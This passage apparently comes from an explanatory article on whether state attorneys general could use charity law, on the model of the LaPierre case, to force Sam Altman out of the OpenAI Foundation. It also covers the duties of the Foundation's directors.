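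LaPierre's case shows that an attorney general can force out a leader whom a charity's board will not remove. The case took more than three years and depended on evidence that LaPierre had spent the charity's money on private luxuries. The closest equivalent for Altman would be a deal between OpenAI and a company he partly owns, such as Helion. An attorney general would have to show that the deal harmed the Foundation, or that Altman had hidden his interest from the directors. Bret Taylor's testimony that Altman disclosed possible conflicts would help his defense.

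A victory under charity law might not remove Altman from his main job either. The court has clear power over the Foundation, so it could remove him as a director and chief executive there. But OpenAI Group is a business, and its board would still have to decide whether to keep him unless the judge's order went further.

Jennings or Bonta could also sue the Foundation's directors for failing in their duty to the mission if the directors had strong evidence that Altman was endangering it and did nothing. Courts are reluctant to tell a board whom to employ, so a judge probably wouldn't order the directors to dismiss him. But the risk of having to defend their inaction in court gives directors a personal reason to take such evidence seriously. The directors in 2023 had to weigh the opposite risk, of being blamed for acting.

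If a court found that Altman had deceived the public or the Foundation, a board that dismissed him could also cite a written ruling based on sworn evidence, and his supporters would find it much harder to call the dismissal a coup. The directors who voted to remove him in 2023 never offered public evidence.
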